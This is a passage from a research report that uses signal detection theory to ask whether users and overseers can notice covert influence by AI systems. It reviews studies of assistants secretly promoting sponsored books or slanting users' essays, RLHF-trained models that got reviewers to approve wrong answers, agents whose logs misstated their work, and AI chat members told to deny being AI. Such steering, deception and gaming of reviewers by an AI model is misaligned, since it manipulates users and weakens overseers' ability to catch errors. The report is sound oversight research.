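An overseer with access to the conversations would have had more evidence of the steering. The researchers had told the concealed assistant to keep its descriptions similar in length, but it still wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books than about others. The blunt assistant wrote 67 more. Both also added caveats to the books they were not promoting, and this was the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. A customer who sees five descriptions once may not notice these differences, but an auditor could measure them across hundreds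 of conversations. The survey question was also poorly suited to detecting the use of caveats. The researchers asked which books the assistant seemed biased towards, and someone who felt that it had talked down the alternatives might not have thought of that as favouring any book.

Learning about the steering changed few decisions. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and could decide again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the concealed group, the share who kept the book fell from 38% to 33%. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, perhaps because the assistant had persuaded them or because they didn't care much about a choice between books they liked.

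### Suggestions that finish a writer's sentences

The bookshop assistant pushed a product, but a writing assistant can push an opinion inside text that the writer regards as their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the attitudes they later reported.

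That experiment established the effect, and a larger study tested whether people noticed it. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The participants were again the people being influenced, not overseers. In the first experiment, they wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. As some of them typed, an assistant suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others wrote without help or read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing.

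The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while those of the control group did not. In the first experiment, the interactive suggestions had more effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

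The shift was almost half a point on a five-point scale. This report assumes that answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible for such a scale but not taken from the study. By this report's calculation, that would give a d′ of about 0.4, and someone guessing from a person's attitude whether they had used the biased assistant would be right about 58% of the time.

To test awareness, the researchers asked people to judge the suggestions and say whether the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who had used it called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most also denied that it had affected their thinking or arguments. These answers concern two of the things a person can miss: the steering itself and its effect on them.

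The first answer suggests that many people missed the slant, but it is hard to say how many could have detected it. In the designs that Dolan and Science News describe, the comparison groups had no unbiased assistant to rate, so there is no false-alarm rate. If 5% of people would call a balanced assistant unbalanced, the quarter who did not call this one balanced would correspond to a d′ of nearly 1. If 20% would, d′ would be below 0.2 (this report's calculations). The phrase also combines two judgements. A suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced, and people tend to find their own opinions reasonable. The Transmitter describes experiments in which people often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair" when the models were echoing their views.

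The denials of influence are even weaker evidence. If half of the writers moved by one point and the rest did not move, the average shift would still be half a point, but half of the denials would be true.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how such a slant might go unnoticed. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw. Each suggestion could therefore pass inspection, because the bias was in the selection. A writer can notice that bias only by thinking of the arguments that never appeared. The study was not strictly causal, but this explanation can be tested. If it is right, people should detect the slant much better when they compare a whole session's suggestions with those of a balanced assistant than when they judge them one by one.

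In the second experiment, some writers received a warning about the bias beforehand and others received an explanation of it afterwards, but their attitudes still shifted as much as everyone else's. If the warned writers believed the warning, they knew about the bias that influenced them, so its influence on them was not covert.

### Reviewers who approve wrong answers

People who check an AI system's work have an advantage over shoppers and writers because they know that something may be wrong. They usually look for errors rather than hidden agendas. But an error that comes with a persuasive argument for approving it also steers the reviewer, whether or not anyone intended that.

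The best-known evidence comes from models that are older and much smaller than those now in use. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve. The study compared evaluators' judgements of each model's output from before and after this training. Thirty-five people checked answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience checked code. Those checking answers saw the model's argument for each one and had three minutes to decide which of two was right. Those checking code had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators were overseers only in a limited sense, since they could check the output but not intervene.

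After training, the models were hardly any better at the tasks, but evaluators approved many more of their wrong outputs. Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives. In signal detection terms they are misses, because the evaluators had to detect errors.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved | All judgements that were mistaken | Change in approvals | Implied change in correct outputs rejected |
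|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on evaluators' judgements | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points | +5 points |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points | −1 point |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points | 0 points |

The evaluators seem to have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If they had only become more lenient, because the trained models sounded more competent, they should also have rejected far fewer correct outputs. As a share of all outputs, these wrongful rejections hardly fell in any of the three comparisons, and in one they rose. The last column gives this report's calculation of the change, which assumes that the model is right as often as before. Approving a wrong output adds to both approvals and mistakes, while rejecting a correct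 one adds to mistakes and subtracts from approvals, so wrongful rejections must change by half the difference between the rise in mistakes and the rise in approvals. In the first comparison, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain why they did worse. But some of the model's faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and its code was harder to read, which made people more dependent on those tests. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval, so it had learned to satisfy the kind of check that evaluators make.

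Wen and colleagues also tried using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as an overseer. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code on a hidden cue, but not much better than guessing on programs from their own model. Success at detecting faults that researchers have planted may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can catch faults that training has shaped to get past a reviewer. The same doubt applies to human reviewers, since most experiments on them use planted faults.

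### Checking the work of agents

AI agents carry out whole tasks rather than just answering questions, which gives reviewers more to check and more ways to miss a fault. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, the 36 participants readily identified visible failures in a coding agent's programs. When defects were silent, some participants ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the fault, and some misread the evidence they had.

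Only the last group failed to detect a fault in what they had seen. The others never saw the decisive evidence, although they could have obtained it. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish whether cues are accessible to overseers from whether overseers can detect them. A d′ calculated from ordinary reviews combines the two failures, so the remedy for a low value might be better tests or better training in how to read the results.

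Some people choose not to check an AI's output. Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without checking it. One said, "I do not think it is an awareness problem", and blamed a lack of discipline. Others realised only later that they had stopped checking, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist. These are recollections from a small group, but the misses they describe don't reflect poor sensitivity or a strict criterion, because both concepts assume that the person examined the evidence.

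Showing people more of what an agent did doesn't necessarily help them notice its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, who used or reviewed an agent that browses the web. In the first study, participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The researchers had not planted the agent's errors. One participant who was ordering food read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart visible in the browser contained two.

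In the second study, people used different summaries of the agent's work to judge whether its finished answers were correct. They caught the fewest errors when the summary was a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task in a "reasonable" way. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a page, so a reasonable process is a poor sign that the answer is right. It reassured these people, whereas in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, elaborate descriptions of the process led one language model to reject almost everything. A human and an automatic overseer could therefore make opposite mistakes about the same report.

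For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

### Which threshold did each study test?

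These experiments all bear on whether people notice, but they tested different thresholds, and some tested neither.

| Study | Who was tested | How the study measured noticing | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Targets | A yes/no question about bias, then naming the favoured books | Subjective threshold; ability to name the books only among those who said yes |
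| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Targets | Whether the suggestions were balanced and had influenced the writer | Subjective threshold, without a false-alarm rate |
| Wen and colleagues | Overseers whom the output could also persuade | A judgement of every output as right or wrong | Closest to the objective threshold, but for errors |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Overseers of a coding agent | Whether they found and fixed defects while working | Performance in practice, which also depends on what they chose to check |
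| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Users who checked an agent's work | Whether they found errors and judged answers correctly | Performance with the information that each interface showed |

The study by Wen and colleagues comes closest to testing the objective threshold because evaluators had to judge every output. But the evaluators saw one model's argument at a time and could lean towards agreeing with it, rather than having to choose between a sound output and a misleading one. The results show that people often failed to recognise errors within a time limit, not that the errors were undetectable.

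In the two large studies of targets, most people did not report the steering when asked in general terms. This does not show that they could not tell, because some of those who did not report it in the bookshop study may have known about it. One more question in the bookshop survey could have largely settled whether they did. If the survey had shown all 403 people in the concealed group five recommendations, explained that one book was sponsored and asked them to pick it, a result at chance would have ruled out a d′ above roughly 0.15 (this report's calculation).

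## How much do overseers differ, and does pooling their judgements help?

A group's d′ may be close to zero because nobody in it could detect the influence, or because a few people could and the rest couldn't. An organisation that appoints overseers needs to know which, because in the second case it can hire the people who could. The experiments on steering don't settle this, since each bookshop customer, for example, had only one conversation. Researchers know more about a related skill, recognising that an AI is involved at all. People who spot AI writing easily may be no better than others at noticing that it favours a brand, but the studies of recognising AI do show how widely people can differ and how easily a test can miss the differences.

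### Two judgements per person

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into teams of three that discussed a task by text for ten minutes. Some teams had one or two AI members, which were told to write casually, make small spelling mistakes and deny being an AI. The participants had no oversight task and did not know that AI systems might take part. Afterwards they marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure", giving 1,572 judgements.

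Participants called 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones AI. That gives a d′ of 0.117, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Yan and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the two apart, but the interval includes values over 0.2, the limit used in the protocol above. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the researchers treated each person's two judgements as if they came from different people.

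Yan and colleagues report a β of 1.065 and describe it as a slight tendency to answer "human". But as explained earlier, β comes out near 1 whenever d′ is small. The criterion, c, is about 0.54, which is a clear reluctance to answer "AI". Part of that reluctance depends on how one counts the 257 "not sure" answers. The paper describes leaving them out, but its published rates match the first row of this table, calculated for this report from the published counts.

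| "Not sure" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not flagging | 31.7% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 37.7% | 33.1% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counted as flagging | 47.7% | 44.2% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The criterion moves a good deal and d′ hardly at all, so the unsure participants were not sitting on much unreported knowledge.

Participants rated AI teammates as slightly less human than human teammates, with averages of 5.10 and 5.40 on a seven-point scale. The difference is statistically clear but small, corresponding to a d′ of about 0.18 (this report's calculation). It may reflect how much participants liked their teammates more than their ability to detect AI, because half of the AI teammates had instructions to be argumentative, and participants also rated the AI teammates as less supportive.

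### Could the average conceal a skilled minority?

Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant, with an average of −0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.70. They conclude that detection was "uniformly poor" and that the average did not hide a minority of good detectors, but each person made only two judgements, which is too few to support that conclusion.

Someone who judged one AI teammate and one human teammate can get only three d′ scores. With the correction that the researchers apply to rates of 0% and 100%, the score is 1.35 for calling only the AI teammate an AI, −1.35 for calling only the human an AI, and 0 for giving both the same label. A skilled detector and someone guessing at random can therefore get the same score. An individual d′ can't be calculated for people whose partners were both human or both AI. The paper's summary lists all 786 people, but the width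 of the interval it gives for the average d′ fits a sample of about 350, roughly the number who had one partner of each kind.

On this scale, a standard deviation of 0.70 means about 13% of these people were right about both partners, 14% mistook each partner for the other, and the remaining 73% didn't distinguish between them (this report's calculation). Some of the 13% may have been skilled and others lucky, but we can't tell which from the data.

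The group average limits how many participants could have been skilled. If a few had a d′ of 2 and no response bias, and everyone else was at chance, the results from teams with one AI and two humans would allow up to about 7% of participants to be that good (this report's calculation). Even at that upper limit, skilled people would be too rare to protect the public, but an organisation that needs five reviewers could expect to find enough by testing a hundred applicants.

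The same noise undermines the paper's finding that d′ was unrelated to AI literacy, personality or education. Suppose people's true d′ varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 and had a correlation of 0.5 with AI literacy. Noise would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.16 (this report's calculation). Yan and colleagues found 0.075, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.18. That interval includes 0.16, so they can't rule out a relationship that strong.

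### What a classifier found in the same conversations

The conversations contained plenty of evidence about which teammates were AI. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to identify them from ten features of each teammate's messages, such as word choice and reply time. On teams outside its training data, the area under its ROC curve was 0.983, equivalent to a d′ of about 3. In teams with exactly one AI member, it gave that member the highest score 95.3% of the time, while guessing would do so a third of the time. Removing reply times made no real difference.

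Participants drew the wrong conclusion from some of the same clues. They tended to think that a teammate with a chatty style was human, when it was one of the strongest signs of an AI. They suspected teammates who replied quickly of being AIs, although the AI teammates were, if anything, slower. The AI teammates also used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", a difference that few people would notice in a ten-minute chat.

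The classifier had an advantage over the participants because it learned from conversations in which the researchers had labelled the AI members. Those members all worked from two closely related sets of instructions, so a classifier trained on them might do much worse against an AI system with a different style, just as the probe that recognised planted faults failed on the programs that Wen and colleagues' own model wrote. The result shows that the conversations contained information that distinguished the AI members, but not that an overseer could have found it when meeting an unfamiliar AI system.

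### Five people who were almost always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result. They asked five people to judge whether humans or language models had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from American publications, and language models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one article. All five regularly used language models and worked with text, mostly as editors and proofreaders, and they received no feedback. Checking was their only task in the study, which makes them closer to overseers than Yan and colleagues' participants were, though the articles were not written to steer them.

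Individually, the overseers did less well, and they differed a lot. The last two columns are this report's calculations, which add half a false alarm for the majority vote because it had none.

| Reader | AI articles flagged | Human articles flagged | Mistakes in 300 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 15 | 3.3 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 36 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 64 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
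| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 13 | 3.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 12 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% | 1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |

Reader 3's detection rate depended heavily on which model wrote the articles, which a single d′ doesn't show. Overall, reader 3 has the same d′ as reader 2 and looks like a capable but reluctant overseer. Reader 3 caught 84 of the 90 AI articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including some that had been through a paraphraser, but only 5 of the 60 by o1-pro, a newer model at the time. Reader 3 caught none from the batch in which o1-pro was instructed to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. This reader had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. A person's d′ can therefore average near-perfect detection of one AI system with almost no detection of a newer one. All of these models date from 2024, so the experts' results may not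 hold for the models of late 2026.

Russell and colleagues also tested four people who did not use language models for writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of roughly 0.1, about the same as in the team chats. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39, so confidence would have been a poor basis for choosing reviewers. One of the four used language models every day, but not for writing, which suggests that general familiarity with the models isn't enough to recognise their writing.

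### Why one group failed and the other succeeded

Much of the contrast comes from how the experts were selected. One of the five had stood out in a pilot test. To find the others, Russell and colleagues recruited ten people with experience of editing AI text and gave them five articles that had fooled most of the pilot group. Five people got at least four right and went on to a full set of 60 articles, and four of those scored at least 90%. "People who frequently use ChatGPT" is therefore too broad a description of who can detect AI text this well, since six of the ten did not qualify, although the five-article screen was crude and may have excluded some good detectors.

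Choosing people for their high scores normally inflates the result, because some of them were lucky. Here the researchers kept testing the panel on the other four batches, 240 articles that played no part in the selection, and the panel made its only mistake there. Shanks recommends the same safeguard when people are chosen for low scores.

The experts also had more to read. The AI articles averaged between 625 and 816 words, while an AI teammate in the chats wrote at most about 240 words, by this report's estimate from the settings (about 12 messages of up to 20 words each). But length can't be the main explanation, because the classifier did very well on the short chats and the four inexperienced readers did badly on the long articles. The experts also knew from the start that some of the texts came from an AI, whereas the teammates only learned this was possible when they reached the survey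 question about it.

Other studies of unselected readers agree with Yan and colleagues about the average. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts by humans and six language models. The standardised difference between their ratings of the human and AI texts was 0.04, with an interval up to about 0.12 (this report's calculation), which rules out useful detection by the average reader. But each person made only about two judgements, so this study also can't show how much individuals differ. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews earlier work, including six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, and concludes that detection seems to depend on the reader.

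Knowing the subject doesn't seem to help people much in recognising AI output. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study by Franke and colleagues in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish an AI system's mental-health advice from an expert's. In another, by Wachholz and colleagues, experienced coaches often failed to tell which half-marathon training plans came from an AI. Fiedler and Döpke's 63 university lecturers did somewhat better, recognising 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d′ of about 0.5 (this report's calculation). A hospital that appoints its best radiologist to oversee an AI system gets expertise that is valuable for catching errors, but it shouldn't assume the radiologist will recognise the system's habits.

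### Differences in ability and in bias

Research on lie detection has a longer record on this question. Participants watch or listen to other people and judge whether they are lying, so they resemble overseers of humans. In the meta-analysis *Accuracy of deception judgments*, participants were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.2 and a mild reluctance to call anyone a liar (this report's calculation).

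Bond and DePaulo's 2008 meta-analysis of 247 samples examined whether some people are better than others at telling lies from truths. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) summarise the findings in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*. The reliability of people's accuracy scores, which shows how well performance on some items predicts performance on others, was between 0.13 and 0.22, depending on the formula. Researchers usually want about 0.7. The reliability of credulity, the share of speakers a person believes, was between 0.43 and 0.75. People who were good at recognising lies were no better than others at recognising truths. These results suggest that people differ consistently in how trusting they are, but hardly at all in how well they can tell lies from truths.

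This is stronger evidence than the individual scores in the team chats. A short test makes every score unreliable, so low reliability alone would prove little. But Bond and DePaulo estimated ability and credulity from the same judgements, and only the credulity estimates were reliable.

The speakers did vary a great deal. Some were easy to read, while others looked honest whatever they said. Law and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 123 English speakers who judged German speakers they couldn't understand, and with 117 native German speakers. If the same holds for AI, how well an influence stays hidden would depend more on the AI system than on the overseer. Researchers should then sample many kinds of steering as well as many people, because a hundred reviewers' judgements of the same three transcripts reveal little about other transcripts.

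Researchers disagree about whether anyone is an expert at lie detection. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008; not the Bond who co-authored with DePaulo) tested students and law-enforcement staff on videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment. He assessed them twice, a necessary precaution when picking the top scorers from a large group.

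The lie-detection findings and those of Russell and colleagues may be compatible, because differences in ability can appear only where there is something to detect. A liar's face and voice offer even a gifted observer few cues, whereas the AI systems of 2024 had marked writing habits that someone who edited their output every day could learn. If this explanation is right, how much overseers differ will depend on the kind of steering. A practised reviewer might learn to spot an assistant that adds caveats to every rival product, but nearly everyone may be equally unable to detect one that omits a single option.

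### How pooling raises sensitivity

Even weak detectors can be useful together. Suppose each judgement yields an amount of suspicion that averages 0 for clean episodes and d′ for steered ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Add up n such judgements. The averages are now n × d′ apart. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total is √n. Dividing one by the other gives

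combined d′ = n × d′ / √n = √n × d′

An unbiased observer with a d′ of 0.12 is right 52% of the time. Pooling 100 independent judgements raises d′ to 1.2 and accuracy to 73%. The same calculation applies whether one overseer judges 100 episodes from a single source or 100 overseers each judge the same episode.

Votes carry less information than ratings, because a yes or no doesn't record how suspicious each person was. A majority vote of 101 unbiased observers with a d′ of 0.12 would be right about 68% of the time. The voting rule also has to suit how readily people vote yes. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal, and they did better with a simple majority than with stricter rules. But people as reluctant to answer "AI" as those in the team chats would almost never produce a majority for it,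 since on average only 32 in 100 would vote "AI" when the teammate was one. Requiring only 30 votes out of 100 would catch about 68% of the AI teammates and wrongly flag about 34% of the humans (this report's calculation).

Adding weak judges to a strong one can make the pooled judgement worse than the strong judge's alone. If one overseer has a d′ of 2 and 99 others have a d′ of 0, an equal-weight total has a d′ of 2/√100, or 0.2. Weighting each person by their own d′ avoids this. The combined d′ is then the square root of the sum of the squared individual values, which here is 2. But an organisation can use such weights only if it has tested its overseers on enough episodes to know who is good. With 50 steered and 50 clean episodes each, it could easily pick out someone with a d′ of 2. Without that testing, it would need around 400 average readers to match even the weaker of Russell and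 colleagues' experts, assuming the readers' errors were independent.

### When errors are shared

Independence is a demanding assumption. If the errors of any two judgements have a correlation of ρ, the combined value is

combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

and however large n becomes, it can't exceed d′/√ρ. The table starts from a d′ of 0.12.

| Judgements pooled | Independent errors | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
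|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.38 |

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred overseers are worth about nine independent ones, and the next 900 add almost nothing.

Overseers who read the same transcript can be misled by it in the same way. If a reply contains no covert influence but sounds pushy, it will sound pushy to most of them. Pooling judgements across more transcripts will remove that error, but adding readers won't. When one overseer reads a hundred transcripts, their blind spot affects every judgement, so removing that error takes more overseers rather than more transcripts. Overseers who discuss a case before voting also come to share errors, and copies of one language model used as monitors probably share most of theirs.

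Russell and colleagues' panel shows how well pooling can work when people rely on different clues. One reader noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, another looked at how the article flowed, and a third looked at whether the quotations sounded natural. The majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. If the readers' errors had been independent, their error rates in each batch imply that it would have been wrong on about 1.3 (this report's calculation). One mistake is too few to prove independence, but there is no sign that the readers tended to fail on the same articles. The panel got every disguised article right, although reader 3 missed them all.

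Pooling judgements reduces accuracy when most people are wrong in the same direction. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of poetry in which readers were right only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. If 101 such readers voted, the majority would be right about a quarter of the time, even if their errors were independent. If an AI system's steering made its replies seem more candid than honest ones, a large panel would reliably judge them wrongly.

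Pooling over episodes also requires the AI system to steer in most of them. If it steers in one conversation out of ten, the average shift in suspicion is a tenth as large, and pooling 100 conversations gives a d′ of 0.12, the same as one steered conversation. An auditor would need 10,000 conversations to get back to 1.2. Rare steering is therefore hard to detect from totals alone, but an overseer who can guess when steering is likely, for example when a customer mentions a rival brand, can examine just those conversations.

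### Which observer should a definition name?

Whether an AI system's influence counts as covert can depend on the choice of observer. In the mixed teams, the AI members were covert to the average teammate, but the classifier identified them easily. The four inexperienced readers would have called AI articles undetectable, while the panel of experts would have found nearly all of them.

For claims about targets, it makes sense to specify the average target in ordinary conditions, because the AI system influences people in those conditions. Someone buying a book, for example, doesn't consult a panel first. Reports of the average should include the spread between people, estimated from enough judgements per person to be reliable.

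An organisation can choose its overseers, combine their judgements and give them software, so claims about oversight should not be based on what the average person would notice. The definition should specify the arrangement actually in place, including how many people or monitors examine an episode, how many episodes they see together, and how many flags it takes to raise an alarm. The average reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates are the relevant ones if each case goes to one reviewer picked at random, but the weakest reviewer matters most if an AI agent can resubmit its work until somebody approves it.

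A claim about whether influence is covert should include a second figure for the best available detector, to show how much of the problem better oversight could fix. This shouldn't replace the figure for the overseers actually in place, because a detector nobody uses can't alert anyone. The claim should also name the detector, because detectors vary widely. Among the automatic detectors that Russell and colleagues tried, the best was a commercial product called Pangram, which matched the expert panel by catching 99.3% of AI articles with 2.7% false alarms. GPTZero, also commercial, caught 85% overall but fewer than half of the disguised articles, and an open-source detector called RADAR caught 15%. A classifier's score should count only if it was tested on AI systems that were not in its training data, since overseers will face new systems next.

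## Can training or warnings make covert influence easier to detect?

The experts in Russell and colleagues' study had learned to recognise AI writing by working with it. An organisation that can't find such people could try to train its overseers or warn the people who use an AI system. Training or a warning may raise people's sensitivity, but it may only make them more suspicious of everything, or harder to sway but no better at detecting influence.

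Training can make overseers more suspicious without making them better at telling steered episodes from clean ones. Suppose overseers flag 30% of steered episodes and 20% of clean ones before a course, and 50% and 38% after it. They now catch many more steered episodes, but d′, which measures how well they distinguish the two, is about 0.3 both times. Evaluators need the flag rate on clean episodes to see that the course did not improve this ability.

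### Practice with feedback

The clearest evidence that practice can raise sensitivity comes from a study of recognising AI writing rather than detecting steering. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, that continued the same text. A human had written one passage and GPT-4o the other. Each person judged 17 pairs that were included in the analysis. One group learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the other got their results only at the end. The participants were mostly volunteers from a university laboratory's pool, and they were neither overseeing an AI system nor being targeted by one.

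People without feedback picked the human passage 55.4% of the time, and people with feedback picked it 65.1% of the time. In a forced choice between two items, d′ is √2 times z of the share correct, which gives about 0.19 and 0.55 (this report's calculation). Greater suspicion can't explain the difference, because people had to choose one of the two passages. Accuracy rose during the session only in the group that got feedback. If that rise was steady, the group's accuracy went from roughly 54% at the start to roughly 75% at the end (this report's calculation from the published trend), so the 65.1% average understates what they had learned by then.

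The two groups were equally confident on average, but confidence was related to accuracy differently in each. People who received no feedback were least accurate when they were most confident, and at the highest confidence rating they were right less than half the time. Their reports were therefore misleading as well as incomplete, and an organisation that acted only on its most confident untrained readers would have done worse than chance.

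Much of this is explained by participants' mistaken tendency to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, when they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this tendency but did not remove it. Some people who received no feedback were consistently wrong, which suggests that they noticed real differences between the passages but misinterpreted them. Judging by the width of the published intervals, people's underlying accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points without feedback and 10 with it. If ability followed a bell curve, about a third of people without feedback would be wrong more often than right in the long run, compared with fewer than one in ten of those with it (this report's calculations). Some of the gain may therefore have come from people correctly interpreting clues they already noticed, rather than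 from noticing new ones.

Everyday use of AI did not predict success in either group. Milička and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in which immediate feedback did not improve people's recognition of AI text. Milička and colleagues' own study tested people only while they were learning and used a single version of one model, so it can't show whether the skill lasts or carries over to another model.

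Feedback also requires knowing which episodes were steered. An organisation training overseers to detect steering would therefore have to produce steered episodes itself, and trainees might learn the quirks of those episodes instead of general signs of steering.

### Feeling more aware without seeing better

Training can change how much people feel they notice without changing how well they can tell things apart. *Subjective and objective learning effects dissociate in space and in time* (2011) reports an experiment in which volunteers practised with masked shapes that they could not distinguish at first. Practice improved both their sensitivity (how well they could tell the shapes apart) and their reported awareness. When the shapes then appeared in a different quarter of the visual field, the gain in awareness remained but the gain in sensitivity disappeared.

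In an experiment reported in *Mixture of easy trials enables transient and sustained perceptual improvements*, researchers mixed easy trials with hard ones. This produced a lasting improvement in accuracy over several blocks of trials and a brief one right after an easy trial. The two improvements were similar in size, but the brief one raised people's subjective ratings five times as much as the lasting one.

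These results are a reason not to judge a training course by asking overseers whether they feel more alert to manipulation, although experiments with flashed shapes are very different from conversations with chatbots. Someone trained on one AI system might lose the skill when they move to another system but still feel more alert.

It is also hard to predict whether practice will work. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues describe studies of masked shapes in which training raised people's performance from chance to above chance, and one in which people remained at chance after more than 3,000 trials with feedback. They could not determine whether successful training helps people use information they already had or see something new, but an overseer can act on the information in either case.

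### Training that only raises suspicion

Police training is a cautionary example for anyone designing a course for overseers. In *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario, 20 students trained in interrogation techniques and 20 untrained students watched videos of suspects denying a crime. Each person judged eight suspects, half of whom were guilty. The investigators resembled overseers in that their job includes judging whether someone is lying, though they judged humans rather than AI systems.

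More training and experience made people more likely to call a suspect deceitful, but the investigators were no better than the students at telling liars from truth-tellers, though they were more confident. Meissner and Kassin describe this as a change in response bias with no change in discrimination. The study was too small to exclude a moderate improvement in discrimination, because the 95% interval for the difference in d′ between investigators and untrained students would extend nearly 0.5 either way (this report's calculation). But it did find a rise in suspicion, which can harm innocent people because an investigator who wrongly suspects them may go on to interrogate them.

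Researchers have had a similar dispute about teaching people to recognise misinformation. One approach, called inoculation or prebunking, uses games and videos to show people manipulative techniques so that they will recognise them later. An early reanalysis of a few experiments concluded that two such games mainly led people to call more news false, whether or not it was. Later, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal and quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation works "without inducing response bias".

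The larger analysis deserves more weight, and it needn't conflict with the police study. Manipulative news often has features that a game can teach people to spot, such as language meant to frighten or enrage, whereas liars give few cues. Without usable cues, trainees may learn only that deception is common and begin to suspect it on less evidence.

### Warnings during a conversation

A monitor can warn people when an AI system tries to influence them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a separate language model suspects manipulation. The 150 participants, who were the targets of the influence, used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. For 10 of its 28 messages, the chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user, favouring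 one hotel or claiming to have human memories.

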